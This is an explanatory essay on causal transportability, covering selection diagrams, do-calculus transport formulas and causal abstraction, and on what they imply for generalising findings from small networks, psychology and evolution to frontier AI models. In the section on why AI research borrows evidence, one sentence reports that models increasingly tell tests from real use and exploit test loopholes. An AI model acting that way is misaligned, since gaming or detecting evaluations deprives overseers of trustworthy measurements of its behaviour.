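# Knowing which causal mechanisms differ before carrying a finding from one system to another

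## What must be known before a causal finding can be carried to a new setting?

In causal inference, transportability is the problem of whether an effect measured in one population or system also holds in another, and how to correct the estimate if it does not. Most experiments raise this problem because people run them in one place to guide action in another. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. A network of city hospitals estimates how much a new respiratory therapy helps patients recover, and a rural region with a different age distribution and different air has to decide whether the estimate applies there. The problem is starker for biologists who test drugs on animals and for researchers who try to learn about artificial intelligence from evolution, human psychology or small laboratory models.

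The best-developed formal treatment is by the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who worked it out from 2011 onwards. It specifies what an investigator must know about the two settings before carrying a finding from one to the other, but it does not provide that knowledge.

### Findings about interventions

A causal finding concerns what would happen if someone intervened. The recovery rate among people who happen to take a drug, P(y|x), can be very different from the recovery rate if everyone in the population received it, P(y|do(x)).

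In an invented town, half the people are young and half are old. Among the young, 80% recover without the drug and 90% with it. Among the old, 40% recover without it and 50% with it. The drug therefore raises recovery by ten percentage points in both groups. But old people seek treatment more often, so 80% of them take the drug, compared with 20% of the young. Someone who ignores age will find that 58% of the takers recovered and 72% of the rest, and may well conclude that the drug does harm. In fact, 70% of the town would recover if everyone took the drug, compared with 60% if nobody did.

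Age here is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. With z standing for age, and assuming that age is the only confounder, the two quantities are

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z)

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z|x)

The interventional quantity weights each age group by its share of the whole town, while the observational quantity weights it by its share of the people who took the drug. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) defines confounding bias as the difference between the two. A randomised experiment avoids this bias because the treatment people get doesn't depend on their age. An investigator who cannot randomise needs causal assumptions that non-experimental data alone cannot provide.

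### Mechanisms

A causal diagram is a way to write such assumptions down. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the invented town, arrows run from age to treatment, from age to recovery and from treatment to recovery. Behind each variable stands an equation,

v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes in the diagram and u_i for everything else that bears on it and that the modeller left out. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat every such equation as a separate causal process, one that stays as it is unless somebody intervenes on it. This gives do(x) an exact meaning. To set treatment to some value x₀, delete the equation that normally determines treatment, put x = x₀ in its place, and leave all the other equations alone.

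A mechanism consists of the function f_i and the probability distribution P(U_i) of the unmodelled causes. For recovery from an illness, f_i describes how a body responds to the drug, given the patient's age and other relevant factors, while U_i includes diet, genes, smoking and the quality of nursing. Two cities whose residents have the same physiology can still differ in this mechanism because one has more smokers, which changes P(U_i). Knowing that human bodies work alike everywhere is therefore not enough to conclude that the mechanism is the same in both cities.

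The strong claims in a causal diagram come from the arrows the modeller leaves out. A modeller who leaves out an arrow from age to recovery claims that changes in age make no difference to recovery as long as recovery's direct causes and its unmodelled causes stay fixed. An arrow there would only allow for an influence, which might be tiny.

### Selection diagrams

The source is the system in which investigators made a finding, and the target is the system to which someone wants to apply it. In the standard set-up, investigators can run experiments in the source but can only observe the target. To draw a selection diagram, the analyst starts with a causal diagram shared by both systems and adds a square node, marked S, with an arrow into each variable whose function f_i or distribution P(U_i) might differ between them.

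Pearl and Bareinboim's running example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York City, where people are older on average. The analyst draws an S-node pointing to age but none pointing to the outcome, which asserts that people of the same age respond to the treatment alike in both cities. A census can show the age difference but not whether this assertion is true, and nobody has run the trial in New York to find out.

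Because the definition includes the word "might", an analyst who knows nothing about a mechanism has to mark it, and needs a positive reason to leave the mark off. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), a lecture, called for an S-node wherever a discrepancy exists. The fuller papers, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) and the 2014 article, call for one wherever a discrepancy might exist.

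Leaving an S-node off a variable is a strong claim, because it assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. Bareinboim and Pearl compare this to leaving an arrow out of an ordinary causal diagram. Adding an S-node assumes nothing, so a cautious analyst might want to put one on every variable. Pearl and Bareinboim consider this case. The analyst has then declared no reason to believe that the two populations share any mechanism, and no information can be carried from one to the other. It may still be possible to estimate the effect from target data alone, for example from ordinary records if nothing confounds treatment and outcome there, but the source experiment contributes nothing to that estimate.

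Given a selection diagram, an effect is transportable if its value in the target can be uniquely computed, in every model that fits the diagram, from observations of the source, experiments on the source and observations of the target. If two models fit the diagram and agree on all of those data but imply different values for the effect in the target, the effect is not transportable, and collecting more data of the same kinds will not help.

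Bareinboim and Pearl's 2013 paper gives an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns an equation for the target effect, called a transport formula, or shows that no such equation exists. A computer can run the algorithm, so judgement is needed only to draw the diagram.

### From threats to licences

Researchers worried about carrying results over long before this theory. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, written for people who study teaching, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect generalises to.

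Campbell and Stanley listed twelve threats to valid inference, four of which concern whether a finding generalizes beyond the study. A test before the treatment may change how people react to it. People in the study may respond differently from people outside it. Subjects who know they are in an experiment may try to guess its purpose. Earlier treatments may change how subjects respond to later ones.

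One of their illustrations also shows the limits of such a list. People who have just filled in a hundred-item questionnaire on anti-Semitism could plausibly respond to a film against prejudice quite differently from people who came for the love story. Yet the few published studies that Campbell and Stanley could find reported either no effect of this sort or a dampening one. A researcher can use a list of threats to identify possible problems, but not to determine whether a threat is real in the case at hand or what conclusion would still stand if it were.

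Pearl and Bareinboim make roughly this complaint about the whole tradition. They say it explains at length what can go wrong but rarely states the conditions under which carrying a result over would be right, which they call "licensing assumptions". In their account, researchers avoid stating an assumption because they would seem to endorse it, whereas citing a threat makes them look prudent. The more explicit an assumption is, the easier it is to think of ways it could fail. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Assumptions are also technically harder to state, because plain English is enough to describe a threat, but a usable assumption needs a formal language for saying what an environment is and where two environments differ. Selection diagrams are meant to be that language.

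The complaint is fair about the form of the older literature, but less fair about the understanding behind it. Campbell and Stanley accepted Hume's point that logic never fully justifies a generalisation, and they wrote that people extrapolate by "assuming one knows the relevant laws". They held that every generalisation includes guesses about what one can disregard. For example, a researcher who studies teaching can assume that the classroom's orientation in the earth's magnetic field has no effect on the pupils, but a researcher who studies iron bars can't safely disregard the field. In a selection diagram, the guess that a factor can be disregarded would appear as a missing S-node.

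Campbell and Stanley had no way to write these guesses down variable by variable and calculate what follows from them, so they relied on overall resemblance. They supposed that nature is "sticky", meaning that the closer two events are in time, in space and on any measured dimension, the more they tend to follow the same laws. Experiments should therefore resemble the conditions of use as closely as possible. That is decent advice for someone who can choose where to run the experiment, but it is less helpful to someone who already has a finding from a rather different system and wants to know whether the differences matter.

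### The knowledge that the theory takes for granted

Pearl and Bareinboim assume that scientific knowledge about which mechanisms stay the same "is available", and they call this knowledge "admittedly, more demanding" than the knowledge behind a single causal diagram. It is more demanding because a researcher drawing an ordinary diagram must judge only which variables act on which. To draw a selection diagram, the researcher must also judge, for every variable, whether the influences on it have the same shape and strength in both systems and whether its unmodelled causes have the same distribution in both.

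Later in the same article they put the requirement more mildly, writing that the knowledge is "not vastly different" from what any principled study of observational data requires, since there too the investigator has to judge what effects omitted factors might have. This suits examples such as their comparison of Los Angeles with New York, where both populations are human and general medical knowledge supplies most of what the analyst needs. It is harder to accept for a mouse and a person, because the analyst must judge many mechanisms, and studying either species alone reveals little about them.

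They also concede that an analyst may have only some of this knowledge, but argue that the analysis is still useful because it shows what one would have to know and how far the conclusion depends on it. That seems right, though showing this is not enough to justify the transfer. In a footnote to their 2016 review, Bareinboim and Pearl say that nobody can justify carrying a result across if the knowledge is missing altogether. It is also not obvious how to get the knowledge, since the surest way to show that the target responds as the source does is to measure the effect in the target, which would make the extrapolation unnecessary. Philosophers of science call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

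The basic theory also assumes that one causal diagram fits both systems. Each variable must have the same direct causes in source and target, although the functions that connect them may differ in any way. This assumption is easy to overlook because the examples readily satisfy it. Bareinboim and Pearl left it implicit in their first paper and stated it in the 2013 paper. It can be relaxed somewhat, since an analyst can start from the target's diagram and add S-nodes to that.

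This flexibility does not extend to cases where cause and effect are reversed between the two systems, because a combined diagram would then contain a loop, and the 2014 article sets such cases aside. The two systems must also share a list of variables. Age and recovery mean the same thing in two cities, but when the systems are of different kinds, someone must first specify what in one corresponds to what in the other.

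Current work keeps these requirements. Felekis and colleagues aim to handle problems for which the older theory gives no usable answer, but they also assume that the source and target share the same variables, diagram and possible interventions, and differ only in a known set of mechanisms. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends selection diagrams to people who affect one another through social ties. Its diagrams have two S-nodes, one for differences in who the people are and one for differences in how they are connected. These diagrams can record a kind of difference that earlier ones could not, but researchers still have to know whether that difference is present.

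### Why research on AI borrows its evidence

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets these weights automatically, nearly always through some form of gradient descent. A program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the network's error on a batch of examples, adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

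*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages in training a language model. Developers first train the network on a vast body of text to produce a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples and reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that a program can check for correctness. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, usually built by a company that keeps the details of its training private.

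The direct way to learn how a training choice affects a frontier model's behaviour is to train several copies that differ only in that choice. But according to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training needs less computing power, but experiments on it require the base model, so outsiders cannot run them when a company keeps that model to itself.

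Even observing the target has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Many of the questions people most want to answer are about models that do not exist yet and so cannot be observed.

Researchers therefore look to systems that they can experiment on or that other sciences have already studied. A university group can train a small network hundreds of times and vary one thing at a time. Psychologists have more than a century of experiments on people and a large literature on how people learn. Evolution has left a long record of what blind selection produced. Anyone who argues from one of these systems to a frontier model assumes, even without drawing a diagram, that at least some variables are governed by the same causal mechanisms in both. In a selection diagram, those variables would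 have no S-nodes.

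## Why does the answer depend on which mechanisms differ?

The position of the S-nodes in a selection diagram determines how to correct a finding for a new population, and sometimes whether any correction exists. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with three versions of their trial in Los Angeles. In each version, the investigators measure the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y, both overall and for each value of a third variable Z, and then notice that Z has a different distribution in New York. Z is a different variable in each version, and each version needs a different formula. An asterisk marks quantities for New York, so P(z) is the distribution of Z in Los Angeles and P*(z) is its distribution in New York.

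### Age

Suppose first that Z is age, that New Yorkers are older, and that the only S-node points to age. The effect in New York then follows in three steps:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y|do(x), z) P*(z|do(x))

= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|do(x))

= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line divides New York into age groups, which the laws of probability always allow. The second replaces the New York results for each age group with the Los Angeles ones, which is valid because no S-node points to the outcome, so the cities differ in recovery only through age. The third line holds because a treatment cannot change anyone's age, so the age distribution under treatment is the one in the census.

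In an invented example, a treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in the young and by 30 in the old. Half of Los Angeles is old, so the average effect there is 20 points. If 70% of New Yorkers are old, the average effect in New York is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 points.

Pearl (2015), in *Generalizing Experimental Findings*, traces this kind of reweighting to eighteenth-century demographers, who used it to predict a population's overall mortality from death rates at each age. The method is natural, but it can give the wrong answer when applied to just any variable whose distribution differs between two places.

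### Language skill as a stand-in for age

Now let Z be language skill, and suppose that neither city's data include age. Skill doesn't influence who takes the treatment or who recovers. It correlates with both only because older people tend to have more of it.

In Los Angeles, 80% of the old and 20% of the young have high skill, which makes 50% of the city. The effect is 30 for the old and 10 for the young, but the investigators do not see these separate effects. Among highly skilled people, 80% are old, so the trial finds an effect of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26. Among people with low skill, only 20% are old, so the effect is 14. The investigators see only the 26, the 14 and the average of 20.

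A survey then finds that 62% of New Yorkers have high skill, and the investigators know nothing else about the city. What effect should they expect there?

New York's population may be older. If 70% of its people are old, and skill varies with age as it does in Los Angeles, then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of New Yorkers have high skill. The effect is 24, as before.

New York might instead have the same ages as Los Angeles and better language teaching, so that 90% of the old and 34% of the young have high skill. That also comes to 62%. But half the city is still old, and skill does nothing to the outcome, so the effect is 20. In the selection diagram for this case the S-node points to skill, and no arrow leads from skill to anything else. The transport formula is simply

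P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))

Suppose instead that people moved to New York because of their skill, and that the city's population is otherwise like that of Los Angeles. A highly skilled New Yorker is then as likely to be old as a highly skilled Angeleno. The effects of 26 and 14 still apply, and the investigators only have to reweight them for New York's mix of skill levels, which gives 0.62 × 26 + 0.38 × 14 = 21.4.

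| Why 62% of New Yorkers have high skill | Share of old people | Effect at high skill | Effect at low skill | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city is older | 70% | 28.1 | 17.4 | 24 |
| Same ages, but people acquire skill differently | 50% | 24.5 | 12.6 | 20 |
| Skill drew people to the city | 57% | 26 | 14 | 21.4 |

The survey result is the same in every row, and each average is correct if its explanation is. Someone who reweights by skill out of habit will always get 21.4, which is too low if New York is older and too high if its schools are better. Pearl and Bareinboim show where the habit goes wrong by writing out the effect at a given level of skill:

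P*(y|do(x), z) = Σ_age P(y|do(x), age) P*(age|z)

Age determines how people respond, so the effect at a given skill level depends on how old the people at that level are. Reweighting by skill is safe if people at each skill level have the same age distribution in both populations, or P*(age|z) = P(age|z). This holds when people moved to the city because of their skill, but not in the other two cases.

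Migration by skill also needs a slightly different kind of diagram. When a city gains people because of a trait they already have, the arrow runs from the trait to S, rather than from S to the trait as in the ordinary form. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) set such cases apart in a footnote in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*. An analyst who used the ordinary form for migration would have to mark both age and skill as different, since New York would have more old people and also more skilled people at each age. The simple reweighting would then no longer follow from the diagram.

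Knowing that the cities differ because New York is older is not enough to arrive at an effect of 24. If every old person had high skill and no young person did, effects of 26 in the old and 14 in the young would produce the same Los Angeles trial results as before. New York would then be 62% old, and the effect there would be 21.4. To choose between 24 and 21.4, the investigators would have to measure age or learn from elsewhere how closely skill follows it.

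More data on treatment, outcome and skill would not identify the right formula either. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that every distribution of those three variables that fits the diagram with skill as a proxy also fits the diagram in which Z is age, although the two diagrams require different formulas. This is why they call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion".

### A marker between treatment and outcome

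In the remaining version Z is a biological marker, such as a cholesterol level, that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the disease. The S-node points to the marker, because New Yorkers' bodies respond to the treatment differently. Pearl suggests diet as a possible reason. The transport formula is now

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x)

The weights come from the marker levels of New Yorkers who take the treatment, not the whole city. Suppose treated patients recover 90% of the time if their marker is good and 50% of the time if it is poor. In Los Angeles, the treatment gives 80% of patients a good marker, so 82% recover. In New York, only half of those who take it have a good marker, so 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70% recover. If half of New York takes the treatment and 10% of the others have a good marker anyway, then 30% of the whole city has a good marker. An analyst who used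 that figure would wrongly predict 62%, because it includes people who never took the treatment.

The formula assumes that nothing confounds treatment and marker in New York, so the marker levels of people who choose the treatment show what the treatment does to the marker. It allows treatment and outcome to have a hidden common cause. If treatment and marker are also confounded, a short trial in New York that measures only the marker can sometimes solve the problem. Pearl and Bareinboim note that such a trial costs more than observation but needs weaker assumptions. It may still cost much less than a trial that waits for the disease to develop.

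New Yorkers might have worse markers on average only because fewer of them choose to take the drug. In that case, as Pearl and Bareinboim observe, the Los Angeles effect applies to New York without correction. An S-node that points only to treatment requires no correction because an experiment overrides people's choices.

### The criterion for transport

These cases all follow one criterion. The quantity of interest is P(y|do(x), s*), where s* means that the S-nodes are set to the target population. This expression contains both an intervention and S, so it describes an experiment in New York, which nobody has run. The analyst must rewrite it so that no term contains both. Terms with an intervention but no S can then be estimated from the experiment in the source, and terms with S but no intervention can be estimated from observations of the target.

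The rewriting uses the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. The first lets the analyst drop an observation that adds no information about the outcome once the intervention is in place. The second lets the analyst replace an intervention with an observation when the two would give the same result. The third lets the analyst remove an intervention that has no effect on the outcome. Each rule applies only if the arrows in the diagram meet a certain condition, which a computer can check.

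For the biological marker, the analyst splits the query into P(y|do(x), z, s*) and P(z|do(x), s*). Recovery does not depend on living in New York once the treatment and the marker are fixed, so s* drops out of the first term. Nothing confounds treatment and marker, so x can replace do(x) in the second. No term now combines S with an intervention, and the result is the transport formula.

A small change to the diagram can block this. Bareinboim and Pearl give a version in which an unmeasured factor influences both Z and the outcome. Suppose Z is still the marker and the unmeasured factor is a robust constitution. A New Yorker who has a good marker despite a bad diet is then more likely to be robust than an Angeleno with the same marker, and so more likely to recover. The city is therefore relevant to recovery, s* has to stay in the first term, and the effect is not transportable, however large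 the samples.

The rewriting can take many steps in larger diagrams. Bareinboim and Pearl show a diagram with two S-nodes, for which the formula combines two experimental results from the source with two observed distributions from the target. Investigators can also use such a formula to plan a study, because they don't need to measure variables that don't appear in it.

### When no formula exists

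If an analyst applies the rules and finds no formula, this might mean that the effect is not transportable or only that the analyst missed a step. Pearl and Bareinboim's 2011 procedure had the same weakness, because it could find many formulas but not all. In *Transportability of Causal Effects* (2012), Bareinboim and Pearl presented a diagram on which that procedure fails although a formula exists, together with a new algorithm that succeeds. They proved that every formula the new algorithm returns is correct and that the algorithm is complete, meaning that when it returns no formula, none exists. In their 2013 paper, they showed that the three rules of the do-calculus are complete in the same sense.

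The smallest diagram for which no formula exists has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden common cause of both, and an S-node on the outcome. In an example with two cities, Los Angeles and New York, half the people in each city have a hidden trait, and exactly those people choose to take the drug. In Los Angeles, a person recovers if they have the trait or take the drug, but not both. So no one there recovers when people choose for themselves, but half recover in a trial that gives everyone the drug. In New York, everyone recovers when people choose for themselves.

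Two explanations fit the Los Angeles trial and the records from both cities. New Yorkers might recover whether or not they take the drug, so giving it to everyone would leave recovery at 100%. Or the rule might be reversed in New York, so that people recover only if they have the trait and take the drug, or do neither. Giving everyone the drug would then cut recovery to 50%. Because the data are identical under both explanations, no calculation from them can give New York's recovery rate if everyone took the drug.

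Bareinboim and Pearl give a diagram in which no S-node points to the outcome, yet the effect is not transportable because of an obstacle further up the causal chain. Such obstacles are easy to miss by eye, which is a good reason to leave the check to an algorithm. Another reason comes from work on ID, an older algorithm that computes effects within a single population and that the transport algorithm extends. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, confirmed that ID is complete but found an error in a well-known description of the pattern of arrows that signals failure. The error can affect people who look for the pattern themselves, but not those who run the algorithm.

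In *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, Bareinboim and Pearl later proved completeness for a harder problem, in which findings come from several sources that each allow only some experiments. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, rebuilt the theory on a more abstract basis that also covers data such as time series, and recovered the standard transport results.

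Completeness means that no formula exists without assumptions beyond those in the diagram. A selection diagram does not specify the shape of any function, so any variable might change the size of the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis and note that an analyst who can rule out some interactions may be able to transport more findings. In the language example, if the treatment helped young and old equally, the effect would be the same under all three explanations.

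Doctors often rely on a different extra assumption. Suppose that a drug halves the risk of death in a trial, from 20% to 10%, and that the untreated risk in the target population is 10%. A doctor might assume that the drug halves the risk there too, and predict 5%. A diagram without an S-node on the outcome would be wrong here, since untreated patients die at different rates in the two populations. With the S-node added, the diagram alone doesn't justify the doctor's prediction.

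Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) compare the two approaches in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*. One assumes that groups of similar patients in two populations would have the same outcomes with treatment and the same outcomes without it. Huitfeldt and colleagues regard this as a much stronger assumption than clinical scientists have traditionally made. The other assumes an equal risk ratio, which also needs support. For example, the side effects of codeine might have different risk ratios in Norway and Japan because variants of a gene involved in drug metabolism are more common in one country. Huitfeldt and colleagues conclude that the choice has to rest on expert beliefs about which assumptions are closest to the truth in each case.

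### Where the doubt remains

Bareinboim and Pearl wrote in 2016 that the problem of external validity could be considered "solved". This seems right for the step from diagram to formula, since two people who accept the same selection diagram and have the same data can disagree only about sampling error. If two people with the same data expect effects of 20 and 24 in New York, they disagree about why New Yorkers have better language skills, and better mathematics cannot settle that disagreement.

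The theorists mostly leave that question to others. Rabel and Runge say they do not investigate how to discover the structures their models depend on. Bareinboim and Pearl mention in a footnote that algorithms might help infer a causal diagram from data. Statisticians have since developed methods for detecting which mechanisms differ. An analyst who cannot choose between diagrams may still be able to give a range instead of a single number.

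In the language example, the investigators could find out which mechanism differs with one cheap measurement, a census of ages in New York. 70% of New Yorkers are old if age explains the difference in skill, 50% if schooling does, and 57% if people moved there because of their skill. But the investigators would think to take a census only if they already suspected that age, and not skill, determines how people respond to the treatment.

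## When do two systems count as sharing a mechanism?

A selection diagram compares source and target variable by variable, so the number of S-nodes it needs depends on which variables the analyst includes. Two programs that add three whole numbers, a, b and c, illustrate this. Program 1 adds a and b, then adds c to the result. Program 2 adds b and c, then adds the result to a. Both programs return the same sum for every input.

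If we interrupt each program halfway and set its intermediate sum to 0, Program 1 still adds c and returns 3, while Program 2 still adds a and returns 1. A claim about inputs and outputs, such as "raising a by 10 raises the total by 10", carries over from one program to the other, but a claim about the effect of editing the intermediate sum does not.

A diagram that contains only a, b, c and the total needs no S-nodes. If the analyst adds the intermediate sum, it needs two. One S-node points to the intermediate sum, which is a + b in the first program and b + c in the second. The other points to the total, because the first program adds c last and the second adds a last. Whether the programs share a mechanism therefore depends on which variables and interventions the analyst cares about.

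### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of such levels in his book *Vision* (1982). His computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. The adding programs are the same at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level, yet they could run on identical chips. If one program ran on two kinds of chip, only the implementation would differ. Similarity at one level is therefore weak evidence of similarity at another.

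In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use Marr's levels to compare minds with neural networks. They argue that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar help describe the problems that both have to solve. This claim is about the computational level, so it could be true even if minds and neural networks solve those problems in different ways.

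Marr's levels are informal. Causal abstraction is a more exact way to say that a simple causal model correctly describes a detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with a detailed model L and a simple model H. The analyst supplies two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and the other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

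τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here L_i is the detailed model after intervention i, and Run gives the values that all the variables then take. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the detailed model and translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the simple model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether it is true that either both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. A simple model compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two answers. They also give a small neural network that does the task on numbers. In its first layer, one neuron subtracts the second number of the first pair from the first, another does the reverse, and both turn negative results into zero. Both neurons are zero only if the numbers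 match. Together they correspond to the single variable "the first pair matches", and setting both to zero makes the network behave as if the pair matched.

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of neurons for each variable in the simple model. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned this task from examples, in which researchers could not find such groups. They could match the variables to the network only after rotating the space of neuron values, so that each variable corresponded to weighted combinations of many neurons.

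A description can also be too coarse to support interventions. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it. Raising total cholesterol by 20 therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind increases.

Total cholesterol might still be a usable variable in a population where the two kinds always rise in the same proportion, but it would fail in a population with a different proportion, even if every body worked in the same way. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) addresses the general problem that an abstraction may hold only under certain distributions of the unmodelled causes. An S-node can mark a difference in those distributions, so a difference between two populations can invalidate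 the variables as well as the numbers.

### Judging both sides at the same grain

Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since the 1960s. Hilary Putnam pointed out that a mammal, a reptile and an octopus might all feel pain although their brains are very different. If so, pain cannot be identical to any one kind of brain state. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and Jerry Fodor used it to argue that psychology need not reduce to more basic sciences.

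William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that the argument for multiple realizability describes mental states in less detail than brain states. Its proponents count whatever an octopus and a person feel as the same pain, but treat any anatomical difference as making two brain states distinct. If the pains were described in more detail, they would differ too, and if the brains were described in less, they might match. Bechtel and Mundale observe that neuroscientists routinely identify corresponding brain areas across species, partly by what those areas do.

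This is a fair objection to many claims of the form "same function, different mechanism", but it leaves open which grain to use. The adding programs are alike when both are described coarsely and different when both are described finely. Each comparison uses the same grain for both programs, and both comparisons are correct. The choice between them depends only on the question someone wants to answer.

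Two systems can match at one level and differ widely at another. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They varied the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections, and found that widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. A biologist can treat these circuits as the same when only the rhythm matters, but not when predicting the effect of a drug that halves the strength of one connection, because circuits with nearly the same rhythm may respond differently to the drug.

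### Which parts of two networks correspond?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. They often report that two models share a mechanism or a circuit, meaning a part of the network that performs a particular task. But Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that the field uses the word "mechanistic" in four ways. In the narrowest, a mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects, which is close to its meaning in a selection diagram. In a broader one, any study of a model's insides counts as mechanistic, even if it involves no interventions.

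Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean to find the "same" circuit in a second language model. He discusses attention heads, which draw information from earlier parts of the text when a model processes a word. The order of the heads within a layer is usually arbitrary, so even if two models have the same design and training data, there is no reason for head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both. Trott therefore proposes five ways circuits may correspond.

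| Axis | What the two models would have in common |
|---|---|
| Function | Both contain parts that do the same job, wherever those parts are |
| Development | The parts emerge at a similar point in training |
| Position | The parts are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relation | The parts interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configuration | The parts occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations |

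Trott treats function as the minimum and the other four criteria as further evidence. His best candidate for a mechanism that many models share is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes. The heads emerge at similar times, tend to occur at similar relative depths and, by definition, work with another kind of head that looks at the previous word. They therefore meet four of the five criteria.

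To try out the framework, Trott studied an even simpler behaviour, attention to the immediately preceding token. A token is a word or part of a word. For each head h he computed

R_h = (1/(n−1)) Σ_{i=2..n} A_h(i, i−1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A_h(i, i−1) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. A head that looked only at the preceding token would score 1.

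He used Pythia, a family of openly released research models, in sizes of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. He had nine models of each size, trained on the same data with different random seeds, for 36 in all. At 16 points in each model's training, he gave it sentences from ten English stories and recorded the highest score any head reached.

Strong attention to the previous token consistently emerged at around 1,000 training steps, when a model had processed about two billion tokens. A single curve with training step as its only input accounted for most of the variation across all sizes and seeds (R² = 0.95). In larger models, this attention emerged somewhat earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

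The heads' layer positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads emerged in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Across model sizes, Trott found only some tendency for this kind of attention to peak in the middle layers.

The 0.95 figure is a little less impressive than it looks. Every curve starts low and ends high, so one common curve would fit fairly well even if the timing differed somewhat between models. The snapshots near the onset are also hundreds of steps apart. The models had the same training data and nearly the same design. Trott chose such a narrow group on purpose, reasoning that if findings generalise anywhere, they should generalise across models this similar.

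A more important limit, which he acknowledges, is that he measured where heads attend without removing or editing any of them to see what they contribute to predictions. The study therefore does not test his minimum criterion, function. Its results do suggest which kinds of claim might carry over between these models. Someone could reasonably expect a tenth seed to acquire this attention pattern at about the same time as the other nine, but someone who wanted to switch the head off would first have to search for it in each model.

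### Do networks come to represent the world alike?

Capable networks would be much easier to compare if they all ended up with the same internal variables. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes something similar. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. According to the hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network was trained on images and another on text.

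Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's representation and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's, then counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Representations with more dimensions look more alike by chance. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions and used the similarity that remained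 as the baseline.

They then checked how closely similarity tracked the language model's capability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the overlap shows even this much. With only 1,024 items, two models may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available. Given millions of items, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap fell from an already low 0.135, or one or two shared neighbours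 out of ten, to 0.008. Agreement held steady when they defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection. They take this to mean that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

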